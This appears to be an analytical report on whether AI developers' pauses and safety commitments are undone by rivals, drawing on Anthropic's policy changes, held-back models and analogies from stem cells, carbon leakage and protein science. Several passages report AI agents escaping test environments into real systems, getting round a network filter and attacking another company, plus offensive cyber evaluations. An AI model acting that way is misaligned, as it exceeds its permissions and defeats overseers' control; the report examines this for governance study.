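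Anthropic had such a clause from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces its history. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A footnote let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards a global catastrophe and AI could help to defend against it. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards in a much less extreme situation, when another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then press the US government to regulate.

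These clauses undermine the argument that replacements would be worse. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, and each company allows itself to drop to the level of its least careful rival. All three could end up at 3. If the company at 8 left, the other two could still end up at 3, so its departure would not reduce safety. If the company at 3 left, the others could fall only to 6. A careful company therefore differs less from the companies that would replace it the more freely it uses its clause.

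The clauses allow companies to loosen their safeguards but don't require it. Anthropic now also promises to make a serious effort to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. If all three companies in the example did that and could afford it, they would end up at 8. But good safeguards are often expensive, and the promise doesn't cover those that cost much more than Anthropic's own.

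### Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause.

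Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3, published on 24 February. According to Williams and Freund, its main reason was a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result none of them wants. Its reasoning was that the risk of catastrophe depends on all frontier developers. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and the others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would be less able to do safety research. Anthropic therefore used the argument about worse replacements to justify changing its own rules.

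| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for future models | Strict, unless rivals don't match them | Stricter only if rivals' are too, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a future capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Anthropic must argue that it has made the risk acceptable once a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A single, higher threshold: AI that fits two years of progress into one |
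| Public reporting | Reports on whether models had reached a threshold | Reports every three to six months on overall risk, including from some unreleased models |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including its protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it doesn't regard as binding. If it goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are just as risky, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report that gives this reason.

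In principle, both the old and the new policy depend on what rivals do. The change matters most when nobody knows what they are doing. In that case, Anthropic would have had to make its safeguards stricter under the old policy but doesn't have to under the new one, so its uncertainty about rivals now counts in favour of going ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 at Anthropic, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. He said that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals, and he wished the first version hadn't given so strong an impression that Anthropic would stop alone. Anthropic expected its models to reach the next thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from well-funded state hackers by then, except by pausing, possibly for years, or prioritising security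 so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought this prospect gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold.

He also thought pausing alone would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and hire. In his view, some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, and a company in the lead can propose a truce more credibly than one that is losing. He didn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but thought nobody could say in advance when one would be right.

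His points about incentives come from experience inside the company and are fairly convincing, but his predictions about rivals are much weaker evidence because no frontier developer had tried a long pause. Irving and Mowshowitz disagree with those predictions.

### The reaction to the change

Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, because they thought it better to admit the limits of what a company will do than to leave promises in place that it won't fulfill. They also liked the new risk reports, since no other frontier developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

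But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old pledge would have drawn heavy public criticism and perhaps action from regulators, while a report that admits to a high risk and justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. An independent reviewer gets involved only in narrow circumstances. They thought that if regulation is the only answer to a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

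They worried less about losing the pledge partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. If they were right, the pledge was useful mainly because breaking it would have been embarrassing. Other people had taken it more literally. One critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company, and another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what or who had relied on it.

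The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change. One of its reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Amodei's later promise to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely restores some of what version 3 removed.

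### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei says that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract staff. The best evidence for this is the spread of policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union used such frameworks as a basis for regulation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features the policies share, such as schedules for testing models and plans for oversight, but also reports substantial differences between them.

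The companies in SaferAI's study published their frameworks after promising at the Seoul summit to do so, and new laws in California and Europe now require or encourage such frameworks. Anthropic probably provided the model, and much of the pressure probably came from governments, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

The companies copied the idea of a framework more than its contents. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had on each criterion. Anthropic has a senior officer responsible for its policy, and eight of the other companies scored zero on having anyone similar. Ten companies scored zero on having an oversight body outside the board, like Anthropic's trust. Anthropic was the only company to promise not to impose agreements that could stop staff from raising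 safety concerns in public.

Anthropic had not copied its rivals' best ideas either. OpenAI scored 90% for its internal safety advisory group, and Anthropic scored 10% because it had no standing committee of that kind. Nvidia promised regular safety drills. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. A company may not need to be at the frontier to set a good example, but ambitious promises are also easier to make without dangerous models to apply them to.

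The other companies' scores do not appear to be rising, as they should if Anthropic's example were making them more careful. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December, and July's edition, the average of the seven other companies in both fell from 1.40 to 1.21, while Anthropic's score hardly changed. Only Meta improved, after publishing a fuller framework as legal deadlines approached. But seven months is a short time. The panel had also gained a member, and the institute had added indicators on military work and serious incidents, which could have lowered some scores without any company becoming less careful.

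Whether rivals adopt expensive measures is a harder test of a developer's influence than whether they publish similar documents, and protecting models from theft is one of the most expensive measures. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post comparing companies' plans, found that Google DeepMind planned to protect against state-level thieves only once AI could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI intended to write a stricter standard later, and xAI had announced nothing. According to the post, companies' policies also explicitly allow them to abandon such plans. With version 3, Anthropic stopped promising this level of protection unilaterally, so it now sets a weaker example for its rivals on security.

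Karnofsky credits the policy with one difficult improvement inside Anthropic, much stronger protection against jailbreaks on a few dangerous subjects. Many departments had to cooperate, and he thinks they wouldn't have managed it without a written goal. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies. He now expects a few companies with committed staff to do good things and the others to follow. The clearest case so far of rivals following Anthropic is the 2023 policy, and that influence didn't depend on Anthropic being in the lead, since OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available when Anthropic published it.

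## Replacement measured in other fields

There has been no long pause by a frontier developer to study, so the closest measurements of replacement come from other fields, where a government stepped back and others continued the work. Economists have also measured how competition to publish first affects the care that scientists take.

### When America limited money for stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain from embryos, can grow into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory, but not for making or studying new ones. Companies, donors and state governments could still fund any of this research. Mouse cells had contaminated most of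 the existing lines, so few were useful for treating patients.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the policy affected American research. To measure how much others built on 16 founding papers on the cells, they counted the papers that cited them each year up to 2007. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy didn't apply to RNA interference. If American work fell further behind foreign work in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

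| Years | American stem-cell work relative to foreign work | Foreign stem-cell work relative to the RNA interference trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower | 19% higher |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower | 7% higher |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower | 28% higher |

The American shortfall is statistically significant in every period, but none of the foreign increases is. The fall began in 2001, and the August decision came too late to explain much of it, because a project usually takes at least six months to reach publication. The Bush administration had already frozen the grant applications that its predecessor invited, and Furman and colleagues think the uncertainty may have discouraged scientists.

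American work was furthest behind in 2003, at 40% of the level the comparison predicted. By 2007 it had reached 79%, and the remaining gap was no longer statistically detectable. The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions were still behind in 2007. Rich universities could raise private money and build separate laboratories, which they needed because the rules didn't let them mix federal and private projects. Harvard's stem-cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists who worked with foreign partners also did better, and their joint papers fell behind only in 2001. State money came too late to start the recovery, since New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005.

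It is less clear whether foreign scientists filled the gap. Before the policy, Americans and foreigners each wrote about half of the papers that built on the founding work. If each side would have written 100 papers in 2002 and 2003 without the policy, the central estimates imply that Americans wrote about 44 and foreigners about 107. The seven extra foreign papers would then have replaced an eighth of the 56 missing American ones. But the margin of error is so wide that foreign work could have fallen by two fifths or doubled. Furman and colleagues also couldn't estimate the effect on individual countries.

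Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect on the amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on these cells from 1999 to 2010. Americans worked on 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference research and slightly more than in other stem-cell research. This is compatible with the American slump, which hardly affects a share calculated over the whole period because scientists published only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery.

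Vakili and colleagues' data are more useful for showing where the work went. Ten countries with tight restrictions, including Germany and Japan, produced 11% of the papers on these cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Countries with flexible rules produced 54% and 43%, respectively. Within America, research shifted to states that funded it, and California accounted for 30% of the publications. Several researchers in China, India and Brazil told another scholar that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark. However, shares add up to 100% no matter how much research is done, so they can't show whether the world did less of it.

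As in frontier AI, only a handful of laboratories had mastered these cells before 2001, those laboratories depended on scarce materials, and others learned from what they published. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get round a funding limit when their field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reasons for the limit. The first two conditions clearly hold in AI. The third depends on the staff, so a developer whose researchers supported a pause might lose far fewer of them than one whose researchers thought it pointless.

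The federal government spent about $24 million on research into these cells in 2005, which a few rich donors could match, whereas replacing a frontier AI developer takes billions of dollars and a great many chips. The policy removed a source of money but left the scientists in place. Much of the replacement came from American scientists who found other funding, much as staff might leave a paused developer for a competitor. Even so, American work took about three years to start recovering. If replacing a paused AI developer took as long, the pause would gain far more time than the leads of weeks or months between American companies suggest, but those companies already have the money and laboratories that universities had to find.

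### How much of a carbon cut leaks away

Climate economists have studied the replacement share, which they call leakage, for longer than anyone else. If leakage is 14%, a region that cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes lowers the world's emissions by 86 tonnes.

Emissions leak in two main ways. A carbon price raises the cost of making steel, cement and other goods that need a lot of energy, so foreign factories may win some of the orders. And when a region burns less coal, oil and gas, world fuel prices fall and other countries burn more. In many models the second effect is larger. But cleaner technology developed under the carbon price can also spread abroad and reduce emissions there.

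Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, gathered the results of 25 studies, most of them based on models. Typical leakage estimates ranged from 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. When the modeled policy included a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6%.

Estimates of carbon leakage depend heavily on the kind of industry the modeller assumes. Babiker (2005), in *Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, assumed that firms in energy-intensive industries have economies of scale and compete strategically. Some of his leakage rates reached 130%, meaning that cutting emissions at home raised them worldwide.

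Economists can check these models against the effects of the European Union's carbon price, which began in 2005. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, studied trade in manufactured goods and found no evidence that the price had moved emissions abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, also found no evidence that companies had shifted emissions from Europe to their operations elsewhere between 2007 and 2014.

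These results don't show that leakage is zero. The carbon price was below €10 a tonne for much of the 2010s, and governments gave factories many of their permits free, so companies had little reason to move. Both studies looked for production that had moved abroad, so they would miss leakage through fuel prices, because cheaper fuel affects every country at once, including the companies and countries used for comparison. The European evidence therefore contradicts only the more alarming predictions about factories moving away, and only for a low carbon price.

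Both channels have counterparts in AI, since rivals can get a departing developer's chips more cheaply and win its customers, though they also have less to copy. The loss of customers could matter more than in heavy industry, because access to a model, unlike steel, costs little to deliver. AI has a few large firms with enormous fixed costs, so Babiker's assumptions probably fit it better than those behind the average of 14%. A developer that closes also gives up all its customers at once, whereas a carbon price makes production a little more expensive.

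A measure of replacement in AI also has to account for how dangerous the replacement work is. Climate economists can just count tonnes, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but a rival's model may be more or less dangerous than the one it replaces. If rivals took over 60% of a departing developer's work and did it twice as dangerously, the hazard would rise by a fifth even though 40% of the work had disappeared.

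### What racing does to scientists' care

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They upload their structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records objective measures of each one's quality. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the archive to test whether competition makes scientists less careful.

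They measured competition, speed and quality as follows:

- **Competition.** A protein was the object of a race if a second team had already uploaded its own version when the first team's came out. This misses rivals who gave up early, so it understates how much competition scientists felt.
- **Speed.** They counted the time between a team's X-ray experiment and its upload.
- **Quality.** They combined the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the finished structure and data that the team had set aside as a check, and the number of bond angles that are unlikely to occur in nature.

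Hill and Stein then estimated each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists would probably cite the paper about it. They used only what a team could know before it started, such as the protein's type and how many papers had already discussed it. Then they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

Teams were more than 60% more likely to race each other on the important proteins. They finished those proteins about two and a half months (11%) faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

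Important proteins may be harder to work out, but allowing for their size, which is a good guide to difficulty, reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also made a more convincing comparison with publicly funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other teams, so they had less need to be first. Both kinds of team did equally good work on unimportant proteins, but the publicly funded groups did better work on important ones. They also spent longer on important proteins than on unimportant ones.

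From this comparison, Hill and Stein estimated that competition made teams finish important proteins over four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They think the true effect on quality could be larger, because the public groups may also care about being first. Results were similar for human proteins, which attract more rivals because of their medical uses.

They also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how competitive an imagined project seemed. Those who thought it very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer checks. These answers only show what researchers said they would do, but they agree with the archive data and suggest that the problem isn't confined to structural biology.

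This evidence supports the race models in which extra competitors usually make everyone less safe. But Hill and Stein compared important projects with unimportant ones, not three-team races with two-team races, so we can't use their figures to estimate how much more careful OpenAI and Google would be if Anthropic left.

Their theory gives some idea of when an exit would help. In their model, teams hurry because they can't see one another's progress and a rival might be about to publish. AI companies also keep unfinished models secret, so if one left publicly and verifiably, the others would have one less reason to hurry. In biology the relief might not last, because a protein becomes more promising when one fewer team is working on it, and scientists put more effort into starting promising projects. In AI, few newcomers could afford to take the departing company's place, but the remaining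 companies could use its staff and chips to speed up.

Biology also differs from AI in that careless work can usually be corrected, whereas a developer that loses control of a powerful AI model may not get a second attempt. Other teams later produced better versions of most of the poor structures, so the lasting damage was mainly the cost of redoing the work, which Hill and Stein estimate at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Until they are replaced, the poor structures can delay drug development, because about 35% of those from competing teams aren't sharp enough for designing drugs.

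## Models and training runs that were held back

OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept finished models from the public and postponed training, usually for weeks or months. These cases show what rivals did in the meantime, although much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. No frontier developer has stopped for anywhere near the roughly three years that American stem-cell research took to start recovering after Washington limited its funding.

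### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing convincingly, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, as Tech Trenches noted.

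In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a copy of OpenAI's model that was about the same size and quality. They estimated that the computing cost roughly $50,000, and argued that if they could do it, so could people with bad intentions. OpenAI's caution therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months. Neither model had safeguards, since anyone could download and change either one. In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the delay may not have prevented much harm.

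One person did follow OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said that summer that he had trained his own copy and would release it. After talking to OpenAI he decided not to, partly because he wanted developers to be able to hold a model back without someone else undercutting them. But another participant went ahead, and as in the charity experiment, that was enough to undo the others' restraint.

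Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an interview described in NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei said Anthropic kept it back because releasing it might start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. After ChatGPT came out, Anthropic decided the race had begun and released Claude in March 2023. Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic gave up the lead in consumer AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave a different reason, saying the company had delayed Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. Both reasons may be true, but both depend on his own account.

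If the delay did last six months, Anthropic could have launched in September 2022. In that case, its restraint put off the race by two or three months at most, because OpenAI launched in November. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were. Holding back its own model therefore couldn't stop another company from launching first.

### Claude Mythos Preview

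In 2026 Anthropic held back another model for about four months, and this time an outside body tested both that model and a rival's. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's account of the dates. Anthropic first had what it calls Mythos-class models in February. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, but thought it too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at attacking computer systems. It made Mythos-class models generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against such attacks.

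Between April and June, Anthropic gave access to the model outside the company only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem* put their number at a few dozen organisations. The plan was for them to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI put the initiative's value at more than $100 million. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's own staff also had access, so the company could continue its research while holding back the product.

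In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models, but said that cyber abilities were already improving rapidly. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

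By early May, about four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its simulated attacks. The table combines the comparison in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* with results AISI published later in May for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
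|---|---|---|
| Expert-level tasks on single skills | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| The Last Ones, first results | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones, later results in May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The two models were about equally good at single skills. AISI had earlier given Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level tasks, so a three-point gap means little. The newer Mythos looks better at the long attack, but ten attempts are too few to be sure. If the two models were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Mythos also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Anthropic probably still led in long attacks in May, but by much less than its announcement suggested.

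The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI also thinks these skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. If so, a company that holds back such a model can expect rivals to reach the same level as long as they keep improving their models in general, even without trying to build a hacking tool.

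OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 to a far larger group of users while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to chosen defenders. How the two companies' safeguards compare depends on the safeguard. OpenAI's model resisted jailbreaks slightly better than Anthropic's in Stanford's tests, but outside testers finished with GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI's staff had used it widely. Epoch AI reported that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped attackers, or defenders may have fixed the worst flaws in time. Real attacks are also harder than the cyberattack tests, in which the attacker starts inside a small, undefended network.

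GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a later and more worrying replacement because anyone can download it and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic wants tighter controls on Chinese AI, so the claim serves its interests, but if the claim is right, the chosen defenders had about six months before attackers could run a comparable model on their own computers. They had only weeks before a comparable model was on general sale, although its owner could still monitor customers' use and cut them off. The value of the delay depends on how many flaws the defenders fixed in that time.

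Amodei wrote on 21 October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. AISI's results make this plausible, because a model that was far ahead in February had a near equal by early May. Anthropic mainly gave up sales, since it could keep using the model to build better ones. The Mint column also expected Anthropic to benefit, because the model's power would help Amodei repair relations with the Trump administration.

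OpenAI later adopted a similar arrangement. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it made the model refuse advanced cyber tasks, such as writing working attacks on software flaws, and planned to give vetted security specialists fuller access through a programme called Daybreak. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reported that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in the company's safety framework. That framework gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra whatever Anthropic had done, so Anthropic's example may have influenced the form of the restriction more than the decision to have one. OpenAI still built the model despite its dangerous abilities.

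### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced work. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it strengthened security, isolation and monitoring. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* that it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September and said it would slow down again if it couldn't be sure it had enough control.

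On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

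OpenAI kept releasing models despite these decisions. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reported that the company upgraded its cheaper model to GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. On 17 November, seven weeks after halting GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

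Rivals didn't wait either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, followed by Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) compared the leading models on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
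| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about 57 |

Between OpenAI's September and November releases, Anthropic and Google each released a model that beat GPT-6 Astra on this index. Customers could therefore get a better model without OpenAI, and OpenAI's restraint did little to slow the public frontier. OpenAI also lost little by holding back, since it passed Google in November and came within three points of Anthropic.

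OpenAI made these pauses because it had lost control of some of its own systems, not to slow the field. Better isolation at OpenAI reduces the hazard from those systems whether or not Google releases a new model that month. The replacement argument is weakest against pauses of this kind, because rivals can't undo that reduction by continuing their own work.

It's less clear that the repairs were enough. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that both new models reached the Critical level for cyber abilities and that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Still, it was selling GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its permissions. That is a short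 time to solve such a problem, though OpenAI may have started well before it halted the earlier model.

Anthropic also held back some of its work that summer, after accidents of its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that four Anthropic models had escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error during tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for a time. Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies during tests. These companies were learning from similar accidents at about the same time, so two pauses in one summer don't show that one company was following the other.

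### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the main reasons as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improving its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by January.

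Besides moving staff and fixing security flaws, Anthropic is using the time to replace software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude is helping to write. It is also improving the data and the reinforcement learning environments that will shape the model's behaviour. Mathur reported that before Anthropic adopts major new training methods, it is checking whether they are safe and whether people can monitor the resulting models. These checks could matter most, because a method that makes a model's reasoning harder to read would be difficult to remove once the model depended on it.

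The delay covers only one stage of one model. Tech Trenches said Anthropic was also holding back some newer models from general release until it had better misuse filters, but pointed out that "what sells this quarter arrived on schedule".

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Among the risks, it listed its recent decision to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The essay five weeks later also gave alignment as a reason. Some reports in October said that Anthropic had halted training, but if the essay's dates are right, the run hadn't started and Anthropic had only postponed it.

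Investors could also read a quite different plan in the same document. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of Anthropic's business is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow the frontier on its own, and that it would accept outside evaluators but want everything else to apply to the whole industry. The delay is a small exception to that reading.

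METR, which worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, if all of Anthropic's research stopped for six weeks, it would lose as much progress as it made in about twelve weeks the year before. But its research is continuing during the delay, as is its own use of AI, which METR thought accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

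### How outsiders could check a pause

To know that Anthropic gave something up, outsiders would need both the date training would have started and the date it actually starts. An observer with access to the company's computers could confirm the actual start date. The original date is only a plan, and plans slip for ordinary reasons, such as a late data centre or a disappointing experiment. A company could describe such a delay as caution, and an observer who arrived afterwards would struggle to tell the difference.

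The prospectus gives some assurance that the delay is real. Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, believes that something did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also disclosed the delay before November, when training would have begun, so it didn't invent the story afterwards to explain a missed date. But outsiders can't say how long the delay is or when the safety work is good enough to end it, because Anthropic decides both.

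Checking the 14-day waiting period is harder still. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work, which it allows during those two weeks, and capabilities work, which it doesn't. It also objected that Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will record which jobs used the model or publish the record. For example, work to make a model follow instructions more reliably could fall on either side of the line. Amodei proposed that an evaluator could judge such cases. In the same essay, he argued for a law and warned against relying only on big technology companies to regulate themselves, a warning that also applies to his own company's experiment.

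Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, are the most promising way to check a pause. METR's stay at Anthropic produced an outside estimate of how fast the company's research was moving, which no benchmark could have given. But before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are right to let evaluators in, but that neither has given them truly employee-like access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This secrecy would make it hard for a rival to rely on an evaluator's word that training had stopped.

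OpenAI's pauses were also hard for outsiders to verify. The company itself decided what its September pause covered and when its new safeguards were sufficient. The launch of GPT-6.2 in November doesn't show how long the pause lasted, since OpenAI could have finished most of the model's training before pausing. A rival that wanted to slow down only as long as OpenAI did would have had to rely entirely on OpenAI's announcements.

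### What rivals said and what they did

Amodei published his first essay on slowing the frontier at 10 a.m. on 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies endorsed it within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed working out.

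On the same day, *Fortune* published an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision could cost OpenAI a great deal of money, but Altman had given the interview the day before, so he wasn't responding to Amodei. The table separates stated responses from the actions that followed.

| What Anthropic proposed or did | What rivals said | What rivals did |
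|---|---|---|
| Called for a slower frontier, 12 September | Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed that day | OpenAI paused some work later that month, after its own incident |
| Promised to take in embedded evaluators, 12 September | OpenAI made the same promise | OpenAI let evaluators in, with less access than it had promised |
| Disclosed its pretraining delay, 26 October, and explained it, 30 November | On 30 November OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November |

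The promise on evaluators is the only clear case of rivals matching an action. It requires a company to give up some secrecy and put in some effort but doesn't slow its research, which probably explains why it spread so quickly. It also didn't depend on Anthropic stepping back. Amodei says the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that major AI companies signed in September, recommended similar steps to the industry.

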